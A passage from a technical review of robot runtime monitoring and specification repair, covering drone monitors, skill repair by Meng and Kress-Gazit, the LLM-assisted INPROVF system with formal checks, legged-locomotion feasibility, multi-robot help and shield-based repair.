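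One of their examples is a drone that searches an area by photographing it zone by zone. The controller counts a zone as done once the camera has taken its picture. But if the drone was tilted or off target, the picture may miss part of the zone and anyone in it. Their monitor therefore uses continuous measurements. Between the command to take a picture and the camera's response, it checks that the drone is close to its target and within about three degrees of level. It also measures how far the drone strays into no-fly zones. The team logged real flights with a small quadcopter and ran the monitor on the data afterwards. Its memory use stayed constant at about 13.4 megabytes.

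A second monitor predicts violations during the flight. It simulates the drone's path from its position, its attitude and the wind, and the controller can respond by retrying a location, skipping it, or aborting the mission and landing. In a simulated patrol with rising wind, the predicted miss on one leg exceeded 100 metres, and the system recalculated the trajectory until the drone could reach the location. Later the wind became too strong, and the drone returned to its launch point. This monitor can warn of a failure before it happens, which environment characterization cannot do, but someone has to know in advance which quantities to watch and write the monitor for them. Wong and colleagues' loop can revise its existing assumptions without that knowledge, as far as its propositions allow.

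The liveness assumption that the user adds may also be false, and the monitor cannot detect this, just as it cannot tell that a shut door will never open. If someone has left a pallet in Aisle permanently, the robot keeps waiting, and no observation triggers another revision. An engineer can make the assumption testable by adding a deadline, for example that the obstacle leaves Aisle within 100 steps. This is a safety condition, so the monitor can detect when it fails. The specification then needs a counter, which takes seven extra propositions for 100 steps and enlarges the synthesis game. If the obstacle is still there after the deadline, the robot has evidence that waiting is not working, but it still has no other way to reach Loading.

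## Giving the robot new skills when waiting is not enough

A liveness assumption such as □◇¬obs_Aisle doesn't help if the obstacle never leaves. Meng and Kress-Gazit give the robot new skills instead. If the specification is unrealizable after a revision, their system looks for skills that would make it realizable, plans the motions for them and synthesizes a new controller, all during the task.

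Meng and Kress-Gazit consider settings where obtaining every feasible skill in advance is intractable. The user provides only enough skills to do the task under the original assumptions, and the robot acquires others when a violation makes them necessary. If an engineer supplied the extra skills at the start, recovery transitions might be enough.

### From a violation to a new route

While a skill is running, the system waits until the skill finishes or an input changes. A monitor then tests a triplet made up of the old inputs, the robot's action and the new inputs. When the obstacle moves into Aisle, the triplet is

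({robot_Assembly, obs_Walkway}, {move₁}, {robot_Assembly, obs_Aisle})

The monitor puts these values into every safety assumption and uses the constraint solver Z3 to find which ones fail. Here the static-obstacle assumption for Walkway fails, so the system stops move₁.

The system then adds the whole triplet to the violated assumption. The revised assumption allows the obstacle to move from Walkway to Aisle only while the robot is in Assembly and running move₁.

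Because the system records the action, it can also learn about the robot's own skills. The robot's position is an input, so the expected result of a skill is also an environment assumption. If move₁ once takes the robot from Assembly into Walkway instead of Aisle, the revised specification includes Walkway as a second possible result of move₁, and any new controller must handle both results. For these skill assumptions, the system records only the inputs that the robot can influence, such as its position, so the second result remains possible wherever the obstacle is.

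Before synthesizing a new controller, the system makes the current inputs the new initial condition and puts the interrupted goal first. If the specification is realizable, the robot continues with that controller. Otherwise, the repair procedure starts.

Repair builds on an offline method by Pacheck, Moarref and Kress-Gazit, which treats a skill as a series of transitions. Each transition has a precondition, where the robot must be, and a postcondition, where it ends up. For example, the skill move₁ has two transitions, Assembly → Aisle and Aisle → Loading. A state is "winning" if the robot can currently complete its task from there. The algorithm alternates between two kinds of random change. In the first, it picks a transition that ends in a winning state and changes the precondition to a state that is not winning. In the second, it picks a transition with no winning state at either end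 and changes the postcondition to a winning state.

With the obstacle in Aisle, the robot can win from Loading, where it only has to stay, but not from Assembly. The algorithm can therefore take the transition Aisle → Loading and change its precondition to Walkway. The robot also needs a way into Walkway, so the algorithm adds Assembly → Walkway. The original version of the method kept Assembly → Aisle as well, which produced a skill that might take the robot either way and needed further repair. Meng and Kress-Gazit delete the old transition and get a usable skill in one iteration:

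move₂: Assembly → Walkway → Loading

The system next tries removing each suggested skill and discards any the task doesn't need. A motion planner then looks for a physical path for each remaining skill. If it finds none, the system rules out that skill and searches again. In the example, the robot reaches Loading through Walkway, which the obstacle has just left, provided the static assumption also covers Aisle.

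Under Wong and colleagues' method, the robot would have waited for the obstacle to leave. Meng and Kress-Gazit write that it would wait in Loading, but they presumably mean Assembly, where their set-up places the robot.

If repair finds no skill, the system stops and reports this to the user. No skill can help if the obstacle has entered Aisle while the robot is there, because the robot has already broken its no-collision rule. Repair also fails if the robot cannot execute the new skill reliably, for example because it cannot locate itself accurately in Walkway.

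### Three violations in one run

Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the system on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a small factory-like workspace. The robot had to carry a cup to an assembly table when the cup was full and back to a loading table when it was empty. The robot started with two driving skills and six for picking up and placing objects. A motion-capture system tracked the objects, and a person set the cup to full or empty from a keyboard.

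The specification assumed that a stone and a cone, neither of which the robot could move, would stay in place. It also assumed that the cup would change between full and empty only on the appropriate table. Three events in one run violated these assumptions:

| Violation | New skills | Relaxation | Repair | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stone moves to the table where the robot was going to put a block | Place the block where the stone had been | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
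| The cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it to the assembly table | Drive back to the loading area in two stages | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| The cone moves into the floor region that both driving skills use | Three driving skills that go around the cone | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

After the second violation, the robot was stuck because a safety guarantee forbade it to bring an empty cup into the assembly area and none of its skills started from the region where it had stopped. The violation had not put anything in its way. Repair suggested two driving skills, although one would have been enough. In another run it found the single skill, but took 38 seconds. The results differed because the search makes random choices.

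The robot recovered from all three violations and continued its task, which shows that the whole loop can work on a physical robot. A single run with three violations is not enough to estimate how often repair would succeed in other workspaces.

The repair times also matter for safety. The computation for the third violation took about 98 seconds. The published algorithm synthesizes the new controller for the inputs observed at the violation, and does not check the assumptions again until that controller is ready. If the cone moved again during those 98 seconds, the robot might no longer be in a state that the new controller covers.

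### Letting a language model propose the skills

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of propositions, so random search becomes impractical when there are many. In INPROVF, Meng and colleagues replace the search with a large language model that proposes new skills, and use formal methods to accept or reject them. They used OpenAI's o1-preview-2024-09-12, an early reasoning model, so a current model might well do better.

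In the first step, which they call informalization, the language model describes the propositions and the synthesized controller in ordinary English before the robot starts. After a violation, the system prompts the model with this description, the existing skills, the task specification and the violated assumption. The model returns candidate skills in a fixed format.

A parser then checks the format of each set of candidate skills. For example, it rejects a skill whose precondition includes something the robot cannot control. If the format is correct, the system adds the skills to the specification, relaxes the violated assumption and checks realizability with Slugs.

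If that check fails, the system computes a counterstrategy and explains the failure in a short message. It looks for dead ends, where the robot has no legal move, and reports the safety guarantee responsible. It also looks for cycles the robot cannot leave and reports the goals the robot never reaches. When the cup became empty on the way to the assembly table, one candidate skill would have driven the robot into the cone's region. The feedback included the skill and the rule against sharing a region. The model can revise its proposal in up to five rounds of feedback.

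Meng and colleagues tested INPROVF on 12 violations in four workspaces. The smallest workspace was the factory from the Stretch demonstration, with 37 variables. The others, with 64 to 79 variables, were a larger version of the factory, an apartment where a robot does laundry, and an emergency room patrolled by a robot swarm. They compared INPROVF with the earlier repair method and limited each run to 3,000 seconds.

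In the small factory, INPROVF took 92.36 seconds on average and the baseline took 144.05. In the three larger workspaces, the baseline never finished within the time limit. The team removed the limit for one violation, and the baseline ran out of memory after more than five hours.

INPROVF repaired the violation in 35 of 36 runs (97.22%), with three runs for each violation. The one failure involved a broken folding table in the laundry workspace. The success rate fell to 55.56% without informalization and to 72.22% without feedback from the formal analysis. The feedback therefore substantially improved the results, beyond the effect of filtering out bad proposals.

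INPROVF's speed advantage in the small factory is less certain than these averages suggest. Its time leaves out informalization, which took about 82 seconds. Including it would make INPROVF slower than the baseline for a single violation, though the same descriptions can be reused for later ones. The team also notes that the baseline was unoptimized code running on ordinary processors, while the language model ran on GPUs with heavily optimized software. But the difference in the larger workspaces is hard to attribute to hardware alone, because the baseline did not finish there.

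### What the check proves

A wrong proposal from the language model wastes time, but it reaches the robot only if it passes the realizability check. A proposal passes if some controller can satisfy all the system guarantees in every environment that the relaxed assumptions allow, assuming each skill has the effects written in the specification. The proof does not use the model's explanation of why a skill should work.

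The result still depends on the abstraction. If the specification omits a table leg that blocks the new route, the check cannot detect it. The relaxed assumptions may also fail later, since the system has added only the transition it observed. A realizable specification can still allow the robot to win by making an assumption fail. A badly chosen skill could create this problem because the effects of skills are environment assumptions, and an effect that contradicts another assumption could leave the environment player without a legal move.

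Whether the robot can physically execute a skill needs a separate test. Meng and Kress-Gazit use a motion planner for this, whereas the two checks in INPROVF cover only the skill's format and logic. A legged robot must be able to place its feet and keep its balance, in addition to having a clear path.

Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2025) combine skill repair with a test of this kind in *Physically-Feasible Reactive Synthesis for Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion*. They divide the ground around a four-legged robot into cells and label each by terrain type, such as dense or sparse stepping stones. A skill takes the robot from one cell to another. To test a skill, they solve an optimization problem that chooses when each foot touches the ground, where it lands and how the body moves. The solver can determine whether a solution exists, but only for a simplified model of the robot's dynamics.

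These optimization problems take a lot of computation, so the system uses symbolic repair to decide which missing skills are worth testing. In the journal version, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) report that this reduced the number of optimization problems by 71.6 to 97.6% compared with testing every possible skill. Before the robot starts, an offline stage builds a set of skills and suitable gaits. During the walk, the system solves a version of the problem that takes less computation, with the gait already fixed and the terrain that the robot actually perceives. If the robot encounters terrain that the offline stage did not cover, the system runs repair again.

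Even the easier problems take from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds to solve, which can be longer than the robot's planned motion. The system therefore extends or pauses that motion while the solver works. The team deployed the system on two robots, a Unitree Go2 and a SkyMul Chotu. This work tests physical feasibility much more thoroughly than the Stretch demonstration did, although the formal guarantee still applies to the symbolic model.

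### Asking another robot, or changing the task

A robot that cannot get past an obstacle may have a teammate that can remove it. In *Leveraging Heterogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems for Environmental Conflict Resolution*, Cao, Warnke and colleagues simulated a quadcopter that finds a closed door on its route. The quadcopter cannot open the door, but the two-legged robot Cassie can. The system has the quadcopter wait at a safe location, adds the door to Cassie's goals and synthesizes new controllers for both. Once the door is open, the system synthesizes controllers for their original tasks again. Opening the door removes the obstacle that violated the specification, so neither robot's assumptions have to be weakened permanently.

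A later version by Cao, Ni and colleagues, with the same title, used the humanoid robot Digit and included a hardware test. Digit needed a quadcopter to inspect an uncertain region, but a closed door blocked the quadcopter's way. Digit opened the door, the quadcopter inspected the region and both returned to their original tasks. When one problem interrupts work on another like this, the system stores the interrupted goals in a stack. The initial synthesis took about a minute, during which Digit stood still and the quadcopter used battery power in the air.

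Cassie's version can also avoid synthesis during the task. The original controller includes a spare goal, and the system can set its location later, for example to the region with the door. This works if the helper only has to visit one extra place. Both versions need a prepared list of obstacle types, the actions that remove them and the robots that can perform those actions. If no robot on the team can help, a human operator has to intervene.

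Specification repair can instead change what the robot has to achieve. In their 2025 work on shields for reinforcement learning, Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable and consistent with the observed violation. For the robot with only the Aisle route, such a repair might keep the no-collision rule but drop the requirement to reach Loading, leaving the robot safe but not doing its job.

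Unlike a single synthesized controller, a shield permits any action that keeps the agent in a winning state, so the agent can still choose the most rewarding one. In the mine-pump tests with the original assumption violated, the agent with an adaptive shield scored about −765 on average, while a fixed controller synthesized from the repaired specification scored −1,018. Both satisfied all the repaired guarantees. The shield overrode the agent at 19% of the steps.

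The proof does not limit how much of the original task a repair can give up. The 2026 article by Georgescu and colleagues addresses this with a method that generates several repairs and ranks them, partly by how much of the original specification they preserve. In the article's five case studies, the method found repairs that kept every original guarantee. Such a repair needs no new skill or helper, but it still relies on the revised assumptions being true.
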